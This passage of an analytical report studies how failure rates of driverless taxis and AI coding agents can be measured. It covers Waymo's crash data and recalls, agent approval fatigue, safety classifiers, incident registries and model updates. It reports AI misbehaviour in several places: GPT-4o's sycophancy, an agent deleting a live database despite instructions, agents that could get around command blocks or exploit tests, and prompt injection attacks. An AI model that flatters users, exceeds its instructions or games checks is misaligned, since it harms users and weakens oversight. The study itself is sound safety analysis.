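| Atlanta | 8.6 | 7 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% | Not included |

Waymo's injury rate varies little from city to city, while the human benchmark more than triples between Phoenix and San Francisco. The percentages therefore depend heavily on the benchmark. In San Francisco, the studies' results may differ partly because Waymo adjusted for denser streets and partly because IIHS also counted crashes without injuries.

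Austin's 4% increase is weak evidence because Waymo began limited service there only in 2024. If a fleet has two crashes where human drivers would have had two, its true crash rate could be from about an eighth of the human rate to 3.6 times that rate. Waymo later reported about 11 injury crashes over 21 million miles in Austin, where the benchmark predicts 68.

### What the mileage supports about injuries and deaths

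The record is long enough to support a firm conclusion about injuries on the streets where Waymo drives. The difference between 180 injury crashes and the benchmark's 1,020 is far too large to be chance, and it remains without the correction for unreported crashes. The evidence on serious injuries is also strong, although it is based on only about three crashes, compared with the 58 the benchmark predicts. Given how much chance can affect such a small count, the reduction is probably between 85% and 99%.

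The evidence about deaths is much weaker. Waymo's 271 million miles would fall just short of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock required to show a death rate no higher than that of human drivers, even if its cars had been in no fatal crashes. Waymo says that it has not driven far enough to compare deaths, and it does not publish them as a separate category. A California Assembly analysis counted two deaths in crashes that driverless car companies had reported to NHTSA, but calculating a death rate would require each company's share of those deaths and its mileage.

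Inferring the death rate from serious injuries requires an assumption about what share of serious crashes are fatal. If that share were the same for Waymo as for human drivers, 95% fewer serious crashes would mean about 95% fewer deaths. But the share could be higher or lower for Waymo, because a driverless car may fail in ways that people rarely do.

Waymo has also simulated how its software would have handled real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In the simulations, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results could support a prior belief for conservative Bayesian inference. They would be less relevant to dangers that were not in the reconstructed crashes, such as driving into a group of road workers.

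### New failures after many safe miles

Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes overall than human drivers at 170 million miles, and the figure was the same at 220 million miles, in its June 2026 update, and at 271 million. If the benchmark did not change much, the reduction over the latest 100 million miles alone must have been between about 80% and 84%. The crash data therefore show that safety relative to human drivers neither improved nor declined in that period, even though Waymo changed its software repeatedly and discovered several new kinds of failure.

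Those failures appear in its recalls. In the United States, a recall is a manufacturer's formal notice of a safety defect, and for a driverless car the fix is often a software update.

| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Slowed or stopped for a school bus, then drove on too early | Software update |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for a flooded lane on a faster road but did not stop | Interim measures |
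| June 2026 | 3,871 | Drove at speed in freeway construction zones | Software update and changes to operations |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | No freeway trips for now |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand | Not ready at the end of November |

A software update caused the school bus failure. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's own account, the cars already had a feature that stopped them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. It caused no known trouble around school buses until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software could then classify a car waiting behind a bus as blocking it, and the car could drive on while the bus still had its stop arm out. American drivers must wait when the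 arm is out because children may be crossing. Waymo had driven well over 50 million miles without a driver before the release, but those miles didn't test the updated software.

The monitoring worked fairly quickly. Waymo recorded the first known case on 22 September, about a week after the release reached most of the fleet. Its engineers identified the cause in October and installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

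The repair did not end the problem. Topka, NHTSA's director of defect investigations, wrote to Waymo about a letter from Austin's school district listing 19 incidents. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that five more occurred in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Waymo believed that its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers do. The National Transportation Safety Board is investigating further incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, according to its page about the case.

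In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the repair had been adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the repair was complete. The repair therefore did not eliminate the behaviour, but the rate may still have fallen. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the repair, while the period afterwards was much longer and the fleet was growing. If there were 20 incidents in the first two months and 30 in the next ten, most would have come after the repair, but the monthly number would have fallen from ten to three. A fair comparison would need the number of school buses that the cars met in each period. Waymo says that it has had no citations since March 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents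 It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), but this doesn't mean that there were no incidents, because police do not see every one.

The freeway failures seem to have had a different origin. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers driving systems that date back to March 2022, so the weakness had probably existed for years before the cars encountered enough freeway construction to reveal it. On 11 April 2026, a car in Phoenix passed ramp closure signs and entered a construction zone. Cars there did the same five more times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how well the cars recognized closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. In some cases the software had failed to recognize the construction zone, and in others it had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

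These 13 events happened on only three days. When a whole fleet has the same fault, one road closure that the cars misinterpret can produce several failures within hours. An analyst who treated the 13 events as independent would underestimate the uncertainty in the failure rate, just as the uncorrected standard error did for Waymo's disengagements.

Waymo began to install a repair on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California banned the cars from its freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide.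 Waymo's published crash rates leave out freeways, so they can't show whether the June repair lowered the rate of such incidents or by how much.

The school bus and freeway problems both continued after Waymo thought it had fixed them, which raises Bishop and Bloomfield's bound on the failure rate. The school bus failure also violated the assumption that all the faults are present at the start.

Waymo reported no collisions from the school bus incidents or the 11 closed-lane incidents in the autumn, so they did not raise its crash or injury figures. But passing a stopped school bus is a failure under almost any sensible definition, even if no child is crossing. A regulator who looked only at injuries would not have noticed the problem until a child was hurt.

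### Opening in a new city

Waymo's figures show no large, lasting increase in injury rates in new cities, although a new city changes the operational profile and could bring a period of early-life failures. The rates in Austin and Atlanta, the two newest of its five areas, are 0.52 and 0.81 per million miles, within or just below the range of the older three.

These averages are too coarse to rule out a brief rise in crashes after service opens. Atlanta's figure rests on about seven crashes, so its true rate could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.7 per million miles. The absence of serious-injury crashes there is even weaker evidence, because human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance and a 15% chance of none. IIHS found a small increase in Austin in data from Waymo's first year there, which would fit early-life failures, but chance could easily produce it too.

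The stronger evidence is about kinds of failure. The Miami Herald's *Waymo Freeway Robotaxis Paused After Rider Says Trip Turned Terrifying* reports that by May 2026 Waymo had paused its service in Atlanta while it improved how its cars respond to flooded roads and construction zones. Many of the known school bus incidents happened in Austin, and NHTSA's first investigation followed one in Georgia. But the faulty software release went to the whole fleet, so Austin may have more known incidents partly because a school district there counted them carefully.

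To measure an early rise, an analyst would have to compare crash rates by time since opening across several cities, because injury crashes are too rare in any single city. At Atlanta's average rate, the expected number of injury crashes in the first million miles is 0.8. If the rate were three times as high at first, the expected number would be 2.4, but even at the average rate, two or more crashes would occur about one time in five. Minor collisions could show a difference sooner. In 41% of the collisions that Waymo reports, the impact changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour. An operator could count these collisions from the first week, along with traffic violations and calls for remote help.

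## How users of AI agents extend trust in practice

A driverless taxi company decides where its whole fleet may drive, whereas individual users of coding agents decide much of what their agents may do. They often do this by changing a setting in the middle of a task, usually without knowing the agent's failure rate.

### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy used data from whole Claude Code sessions and a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers run on Anthropic's models. Anthropic could not reliably group the sampled tool calls into sessions, so only the Claude Code data show how users' behavior changes with experience. In the Claude Code data, a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, it asks a question or the user stops it.

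| Measure | From | To |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sessions in which the user lets every action through automatically | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions of experience) | Over 40% (750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% (more experienced users) |
| Length that one turn in 1,000 exceeds | Under 25 minutes (late September 2025) | Over 45 minutes (early January 2026) |
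| Interventions per session by Anthropic's own staff | 5.4 (August 2025) | 3.3 (December 2025) |

The longest turns grew longer, but they are rare. The median turn hardly changed from about 45 seconds, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

Anthropic concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than users gave them. The longest turns had grown steadily instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that capability was not the only limit. Anthropic also cited an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.5 could do tasks that take a person nearly five hours, though it warned that this estimate is not directly comparable to turn length. But METR's estimate is for a 50% success rate, and it is reasonable to supervise an agent on a task that it fails half the time. Anthropic's internal data are better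 evidence, because Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled while they intervened less, although Claude judged which tasks had succeeded.

The rise in interruptions could mean that experienced users watch the agent closely and step in when it goes wrong, as Anthropic suggests. It could also result from how interruptions are measured. A new user can refuse a proposed action at the approval prompt, while an experienced user who has turned the prompts off can only interrupt, and may have longer turns. If those turns are about twice as long, users who interrupt 9% of them are interrupting no more often per minute than new users who interrupt 5% of theirs.

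An interruption is not necessarily a failure. Users most commonly interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had already received enough help.

In the sample of customers' tool calls, a person was involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, where the agent probably had more ways to fail. People may have supervised complex tasks less because approving every step of a long task is impractical, or because experienced users bring more of the complex work.

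### Four explanations for the same rise

The doubling in automatic approval seems to reflect trust that users built through experience. They may have learned which work the agent does well and stopped checking it. If so, their trust is well calibrated, and the coding company could reasonably imitate it.

But the people with 750 sessions may be different from the beginners. The data cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, 152 days later. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day. Suppose half of new users approve everything automatically in 40% of their sessions, the other half never do, and nobody changes. The average for beginners is 20%. If all the cautious users leave or use the agent too rarely to reach 750 sessions, the average among users who do reach it is 40%. The same effect can make the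 failure rate of a mixed population fall without repairs. This is an extreme case, but a milder version could explain part of the rise.

Users may also have wanted the agent to act more independently from the start but taken a while to find the setting. Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, and Anthropic acknowledged that some of the rise may reflect people adjusting that default to their preferences.

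Finally, users may have grown tired of approving actions. Anthropic's August 2026 article on automatic approval contains some evidence for this. By June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets some commands through without a prompt. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same thing. Rules this broad look more like an attempt to stop the prompts. Someone who had learned what the agent does well would be more likely to write narrow rules, such as one that lets it run the tests. The broad rules also mean that many sessions counted as manually approved involve little manual approval.

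The published averages cannot separate these explanations, but the histories of individual users could.

| Explanation | What a user's history should show |
| --- | --- |
| Users learn what the agent does well | More automatic approval for the kinds of work in which it has succeeded, and less after it fails |
| Cautious users leave | A flat share for each person, and lower shares among those who later quit |
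| Users adjust a setting | One jump when they find the setting, regardless of how the agent has performed |
| Users tire of approving | Less and less time spent on each prompt, then a switch after a long run of prompts |

An experiment could test more convincingly whether fatigue causes users to switch to automatic approval. Anthropic could show randomly chosen new users fewer approval prompts for the same kind of work. If fatigue is the cause, those users should switch later or not at all. Comparing people who joined before and after August 2026 would be less informative, because Anthropic changed the default that month.

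### How much approval prompts catch

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention to requests after approving many of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reports that users accept 93% of prompts. By August the figure was 97%.

A high approval rate does not by itself show that users have stopped reading the prompts they approve. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all prompts. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they can be critical when a decision is larger and comes up less often. Plans probably also give them more to object to.

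Anthropic's experiment with planted commands is stronger evidence, because its designers knew which prompt was dangerous. The testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue would produce such a decline, though testers who got through 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start. The testers were also working on somebody else's code, where a mistake would have no consequences for them. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful.

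With the testers' average refusal rate of 13.6%, the coding company's 1,000 changes without a known failure gave an upper bound of 22 serious failures per 1,000 changes. With a refusal rate of 5%, the bound rises to 60 per 1,000.

Anthropic introduced auto mode to replace most of these prompts. It passes risky actions to a classifier, a model that decides whether to block them. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six of the 116 it missed, so a person and the classifier together would have caught just under 90%. A reviewer with a 13.6% chance of catching any command would have caught about 16 of those 116. The commands the classifier missed may therefore have been harder for people too, and multiplying the two miss rates would overstate the benefit of using both.

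The classifier did somewhat worse on real mistakes. In March, it let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted during work at Anthropic. With so few cases, the true share could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For instance, it might treat approval of one action as permission for a similar one later. Anthropic said that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt carefully. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

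The programmer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but noted that 11% of the planted commands would still have got through. He also wanted more independent confirmation that it resists prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. An outside firm had attacked three Claude models in auto mode 720 times and failed every time. If the attempts were independent, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 0.4% on the success rate of such attacks. But the firm used only 72 scenarios, repeating each ten times. If repeats of a scenario usually end the same way, the evidence is closer to 72 trials and the bound is about 4%. Neither bound applies to kinds of attack the firm did not try.

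### How trust responds to successes and failures

Experiments can show whether trust follows reliability, because the experimenter controls how reliable the system is. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked people 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then had them discuss five with a language model. The experimenters told the model which answers to argue for, so that in the first four conversations it was right every time, half the time or never. They used the fifth to measure how much people still relied on it.

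| | Persuaded by a model that had always been right | Persuaded by a model that had always been wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People learned the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| People did not learn the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, people distinguished the good adviser from the bad one within a few conversations. Without it, the model's record did not reliably affect how often it persuaded people, and a model that had been wrong every time still persuaded them about half the time. Reliance started high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors. It did not grow as the advice kept proving correct. In a further experiment with feedback, people relied on language models 83% of the time and on human advisers 65% of the time.

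These were short conversations about difficult questions. In a preliminary test, people answered only 47% correctly when choosing between two options, so they had little chance of spotting a wrong argument unaided. Users of a coding agent can often spot errors more easily, because they quickly see when a program doesn't run. Discussing its own study, Anthropic similarly notes that software is unusually easy to check and that trust may grow more slowly in law, medicine or finance. But the coding company's serious failures include exposed passwords, which may go unnoticed for months. Its staff could know how far to trust the agent to produce working code and still have almost no basis for trusting it with passwords.

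Drivers reacted much faster to failures they could see. In *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), 40 people watched videos while a simulated car drove itself. On one 33-kilometre drive, the car twice swerved hard into the next lane for about 20 seconds. For some drivers this happened in the first ten kilometres, and for the rest in the last twelve. Drivers rated their trust in the car eight times per drive, on a scale from 1 to 7.

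Drivers' trust in the car fell immediately by about a third in both groups and later recovered fully. Drivers watched the road more as soon as the car began to swerve, and less as soon as the swerving stopped. The timing of the failure made no significant difference, but with about 20 people in each group, the study could probably have detected only a large one.

Earlier studies disagreed about whether early or late failures damage trust more, and Ebinger and colleagues suggest that this was because they measured trust differently. One study found late failures more damaging, but it asked about trust only at the end, when a late failure was fresh in people's minds. Another added up ratings made during the session and found early failures more damaging. That session ended soon after a late failure, so the total included little of the lost trust and made late failures look milder.

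It is not clear that the drivers' trust should have recovered fully, because nobody had repaired the simulated car or told them that the problem was over. Even if the car was still prone to swerve at the same average rate, twice per 33 kilometres, it had about a one-in-four chance of covering the 23.6 kilometres after the early swerves without another. The stretch without swerves was some evidence that the car had improved, but not enough to justify trusting it as much as before.

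Trust can even move in the wrong direction. In the robot experiment *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, people's trust fell after a block of trials without errors and rose after they experienced a failure. Both changes were sizeable, each accounting for about 20% of the relevant variation in the ratings (partial eta squared of 0.20). The researchers had not expected this pattern. Growing familiarity with the robot might explain the later rise.

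Asking people why they rely on an agent may not reveal much about its influence on them. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin) reports an October 2026 trial in which 50 professional analysts worked on a realistic statistical problem with an AI coding agent. At four points, the analyst had to choose between two defensible methods, and a coin flip had secretly determined which one the agent would favour. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with an expected 50% if it had no influence. When they later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

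Neither option was wrong, so these analysts were not necessarily trusting the agent too much, but their explanations often left out its influence. If the coding company asks its staff whether they still make their own decisions when they approve changes, many will probably say yes, whether or not it is true. The company would learn more by planting a few harmless but obviously wrong changes and counting how many the staff reject.

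There is no standard way to turn results like these into a single measure of calibration. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites recent reviews that found no consensus on how to measure appropriate reliance over repeated interactions.

### Why nobody can yet fit a growth curve to agents in use

Users' impressions would matter less if users could look up how often an agent fails and whether that rate is falling. But the public record of agents consists mainly of stories about individual failures. It lacks the data on how much the agents were used that is needed to calculate a failure rate and track it over time.

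*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compiles 487 records of incidents and security flaws disclosed between 2022 and September 2026. In one, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025 despite repeated instructions not to change anything. Other companies can learn from this record that such a failure is possible, but not how likely it is, because nobody has published how many comparable sessions ended without a deletion.

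A rise in the number of incidents is equally hard to interpret. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, which would probably have doubled the number of failures even if the agent and its work had stayed the same.

Percentages within a registry can mislead as well. Among the registry's incidents in which a generative AI agent itself acted, real harm occurred in 8% of those with agents that needed approval, 24% of those with semi-autonomous agents and 54% of those with fully autonomous ones. It is tempting to conclude that removing approval multiplies the risk by almost seven. But whether a record involves harm depends mostly on how the event became public:

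| How the event became public | Records | Records with real harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack or attempted attack in actual use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Security flaw disclosed by its finder or the vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

The records include only two events from the first two rows for agents that needed approval, compared with 33 for fully autonomous agents. Nearly all the other records for agents that needed approval are flaws and demonstrations, which rarely involve harm at any level of autonomy. Autonomy may well increase the risk, but these percentages don't measure by how much. They also depend on who publishes the records. When Kumar and colleagues left out the website that had contributed the most, the overall share of records with real harm rose from 24% to 31%.

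Developers have the missing exposure data, but they publish it selectively. Anthropic compared sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures account for severity, which most incident reports omit, but they are shares of flagged sessions rather than all sessions. If the systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, the overall rates would be 6.3 and 7.2 per 10,000, and manual approval would have the slightly lower rate. Users also chose which mode to work in, so the work may have differed between the two groups.

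Pan and colleagues conclude that no field repository yet links agents' failures to their exposure and operating conditions. Pan and colleagues list much of what such a record should contain. Combined with what the growth models and the car data require, the list comes to roughly this:

| Field | What goes wrong without it |
| --- | --- |
| Type of failure and severity, by a definition set in advance | A badly formatted file counts the same as a deleted database |
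| Exposure, including tasks that went well | Growth in use looks like declining reliability |
| Versions of the model, instructions, tools and stored memory | A repair, a new fault and a change in luck look alike |
| Type of task | Easier work looks like improvement |
| Autonomy level, permissions and other policy settings | The reviewer's successes count as the agent's |
| Refusals, corrections and interruptions by people, with reasons | Near misses disappear, or harmless interruptions count as failures |
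| Time of the failure and time of its discovery | Recent months look safer than they were |
| Corrective action and its date | Nobody can check whether the repair worked |
| An anonymous code for the user or deployment, and its start date | Departing customers look like reliability growth |

Software can easily log most of these fields, though severity and the reasons for interruptions need some human judgement. A log of prompts and results can contain private data or trade secrets, which is one reason for companies not to share it. Pan and colleagues suggest protecting the sensitive content while keeping enough detail to reconstruct what happened.

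The coding company could start such a log on its own, but it would record failures slowly. At 1,000 changes a month and 2 serious failures per 1,000 changes, it would record about 24 failures a year, and the agent might go through several versions in that time. Fifty companies doing similar work could together record about 100 failures a month, enough to compare one version with the next, as long as they all counted the same events as failures.

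## When the software or its use changes

A failure rate describes one system doing one mix of work, and the coding company's agent will not stay the same for long. Its vendor releases new models, the company's engineers rewrite its instructions and tools, and the staff find new uses for it. After each change, the company has to decide how much of the old record still applies.

The simplest rules are to discard the operating record after every change or always keep it. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, report that IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, comes close to the first rule. The standard counts past operation as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use were identical. They consider this too strict, because small changes rarely ruin a system's reliability and the old record is usually still relevant,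 though slightly less so.

Suppose the coding company makes 1,000 changes a month and updates its agent every month. If it discarded the record at each update, it could never show a failure rate below 3 per 1,000 at 95% confidence, even after ten years without a failure. It would also have a reason to postpone security updates, since each one would erase its record. A reset also erases failures, so a vendor whose agent had deleted three databases could clear its history by releasing a new version.

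If the company never discards the record, it may not notice that the agent has become less reliable. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 changes a month and fails twice a month for eleven months, and then an update raises the rate to 10 failures a month. After the twelfth month the company has 32 failures in 12,000 changes, or 2.7 per 1,000. This average is only a third higher than before the update, although the agent now fails five times as often.

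### An update that looked good in tests

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. The updated model was sycophantic, or too agreeable. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT-4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

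The automated tests before release gave generally good results, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, although some of its researchers were studying related problems. A few expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

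The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this failure because, like the new training signal, it depended on users' approval, and people often like being flattered. Running the test on ten times as many people would only have measured that approval more precisely.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday, and by Sunday user feedback and internal monitoring had shown that the model was too flattering. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. A slower release would have exposed fewer people, but it would have helped only if someone was checking more than whether users approved of the model.

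OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it concluded afterwards that no launch is small. This is a problem for any rule that keeps more of the operating record after a minor change than after a major one, because the developer may misjudge which changes are minor.

People had also changed how they used ChatGPT. OpenAI said they were asking it for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier. Flattery can do more harm in a conversation about leaving a marriage than in one about a spreadsheet, so the model's flattery would have become more dangerous even if the model had stayed the same.

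### A clean record from a weaker model

For some kinds of failure, a more capable model is a reason to trust the previous model's record less. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written on behalf of METR, assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and relied only on that report.

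If a model has done no harm because it was not capable enough, its record is weak evidence that a more capable successor will be safe. Suppose a model attempts something seriously harmful once in 1,000 tasks, and one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. It causes harm once in 10 million tasks, so it has about a 90% chance of completing a million tasks without causing any. If its successor makes attempts at the same rate but one in ten succeeds, it causes harm once in 10,000 tasks, a thousand times as often.

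An operator that records only harm cannot tell a model that tries to cause harm and fails from one that is well behaved. Recording attempts might reveal the difference, because the first model would have made about 1,000 of them in those million tasks. If the operator's monitoring can detect unsuccessful attempts, counting them as failures provides evidence that may still apply to the next model.

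Developers and reviewers use earlier models as evidence about later ones. In a 2025 review, METR judged that Claude Opus 4 was unlikely to be doing significant hidden misaligned reasoning, partly because of experience with previous models and partly because Opus 4 had limited capabilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses experience with its prior models to argue that any severe misalignment would probably have been noticed. It lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

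The argument that a system is safe because its capabilities are limited will weaken as models improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for that type of risk.

The coding company should therefore consider each type of failure separately. A stronger model will probably break the product less often. But if it misunderstands its task, it may be better at finding a way around the program that blocks commands to the production database.

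### Repairs, memories and self-modification

Correcting one faulty line of a program leaves the other lines unchanged, but retraining a model adjusts many of its internal values at once and can alter behaviour unrelated to the failure. For example, a developer who retrains an agent to stop wrongly deleting files may also make it less likely to delete files that users want deleted.

Salako and colleagues suggest basing confidence in a repair on how often similar repairs have made systems less reliable. Suppose 18 of the agent's last 20 updates left it no worse. If we initially considered every success rate equally likely, the chance that the next update will also leave it no worse is (18 + 1) / (20 + 2), or about 86%.

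Rerunning failed tasks after a repair can make the repair look more effective than it is. If an agent fails a certain kind of task half the time, about half of its failed tasks will succeed when the unchanged agent tries again. The company should therefore rerun the failed tasks with both the old and new versions. It should also rerun some tasks that used to succeed, in case the repair has broken something else.

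An agent with a memory can change its behavior even when its software stays the same. It might note in March that the company is skipping a set of tests, and still skip them in June after the reason for skipping them has gone. Pan and colleagues list the reuse of stale memories among agents' failure modes, and recommend letting memories expire and checking them for contradictions. Memories can also worsen failures that have other causes. OpenAI found that the memories GPT-4o stored about users sometimes made its sycophancy worse, although OpenAI had no evidence that they generally did.

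Two initially identical copies of an agent may behave differently after accumulating separate memories for six months, so the company can't simply combine their records and treat the total as one system's experience. If it periodically saves each agent's memory, it can run the same tasks with the old and new versions to see whether recent memories have increased the failure rate.

Some agents may modify their own instructions, code or training. When an agent keeps such a change, Pan and colleagues propose treating it as a repair with its own version number. Somebody independent of the agent would test the new version and compare its failure rate with the old version's, and a person would have to confirm any consequential change. Pan and colleagues warn that a self-update can damage earlier abilities, and that a higher test score may mean only that the system has learned to exploit the test.

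Frequent self-modification leaves little time to test each version. If the coding company's agent modifies itself every night, each version makes only about 33 changes before it is replaced. A day without failures then gives a 95% upper bound of about 9 failures per 100 changes, which is too high to be useful for serious failures.

The company could instead keep a record of the updates themselves. Suppose it tests 30 nightly updates thoroughly and finds that none made the agent worse. If it initially considered every rate of harmful updates equally likely, the chance that the next update will also be harmless is 31/32, or 97%. But the chance that the next 30 will all be harmless is only 31/61, or about 51%. So a month of harmless updates would not justify letting the agent modify itself unchecked for another month.

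### How much of an old record carries over

Sometimes an operator has good reason to think that a system will be no worse after a change. Of the several reasons Salako and colleagues describe, the strongest is that the change adds an independent safeguard that can only stop dangerous actions, because the new system should then fail only where the old one would have failed too. Even this leaves some doubt, since added safety features have occasionally made systems less safe.

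A change of use can also be favourable if the new work includes fewer difficult tasks and the system's failure rate on each type of task stays the same. For the coding company's agent, a good record on work with many database changes would be strong evidence about work with few, but the reverse would not be true.

The operator is rarely certain that the new situation is no worse than the old one. Salako and colleagues therefore use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the operator states how confident they are of this, along with other beliefs. In their example, a company has tested a driverless car in one city without a death and wants to use it in another. The company is 90% sure, for each city, that the car's death rate is at most one death per 10 billion miles. It wants to be 95% sure that the rate in the second city is at most one per 100 million miles, which is roughly the rate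 for human drivers.

Suppose the company is also 95% sure that the car is no more dangerous in the second city than in the first. The most pessimistic prior that fits these beliefs divides the probability like this:

| How safe the car is | Prior probability | Effect of clean miles in the first city |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meets the stricter goal in both cities | 85% | Hardly any, unless the record is extremely long |
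| Slightly too dangerous in both | 5% | Becomes less likely |
| Almost perfect in the first, slightly too dangerous in the second | 5% | Hardly any |
| Certain to fail in the first, but meets the goal in the second | 5% | Ruled out by the first clean mile |

After $n_A$ clean miles in the first city and $n_B$ in the second, the odds that the car is safe enough for the second city are

$$\frac{0.85\,e^{-\varepsilon(n_A+n_B)}}{0.05\,e^{-p\,n_B}\left(1+e^{-p\,n_A}\right)},$$

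where $\varepsilon$ is $10^{-10}$ and $p$ is $10^{-8}$. For 95% confidence, the odds must reach 19 to 1. Solving for $n_B$ gives the following distances:

| Clean miles in the first city | Clean miles needed in the second |
| --- | --- |
| Record not used | 75 million |
| 10 million | 76 million |
| 100 million | 44 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 1 billion | 21 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |

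The first 10 million miles do not help, because they also rule out the car that fails in the first city but is safe in the second. A longer record can replace much of the new testing, but it cannot rule out the possibility in the third row of the prior, that the car is excellent in the first city and inadequate in the second.

Beyond 460 million miles, a longer record increases the distance needed. Ten billion clean miles would suggest that the car is almost perfect in the first city, and under this prior a car that is almost perfect there fails in the second. Salako and colleagues expected readers to find that belief unreasonable. They advised assessors who get such a result to look for evidence they have not yet included, rather than choose a more convenient prior.

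The old record can be of no use when confidence in the comparison is weak. If the company were only 80% sure that the second city was no worse, which is below its 90% confidence in each city, the old miles would not reduce the requirement under this worst-case calculation.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the method to a car that stays in one city but moves from winter to summer driving. It measures exposure in scenarios, which are short sequences of events on the road. The assessor requires a failure rate of at most one in 1,000 scenarios, and is 80% sure at the start that the rate in each season is at most one in 10,000. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of driving in winter and 9% in summer, so the assessor is also 90% sure that the failure rate is no higher in summer than in winter.

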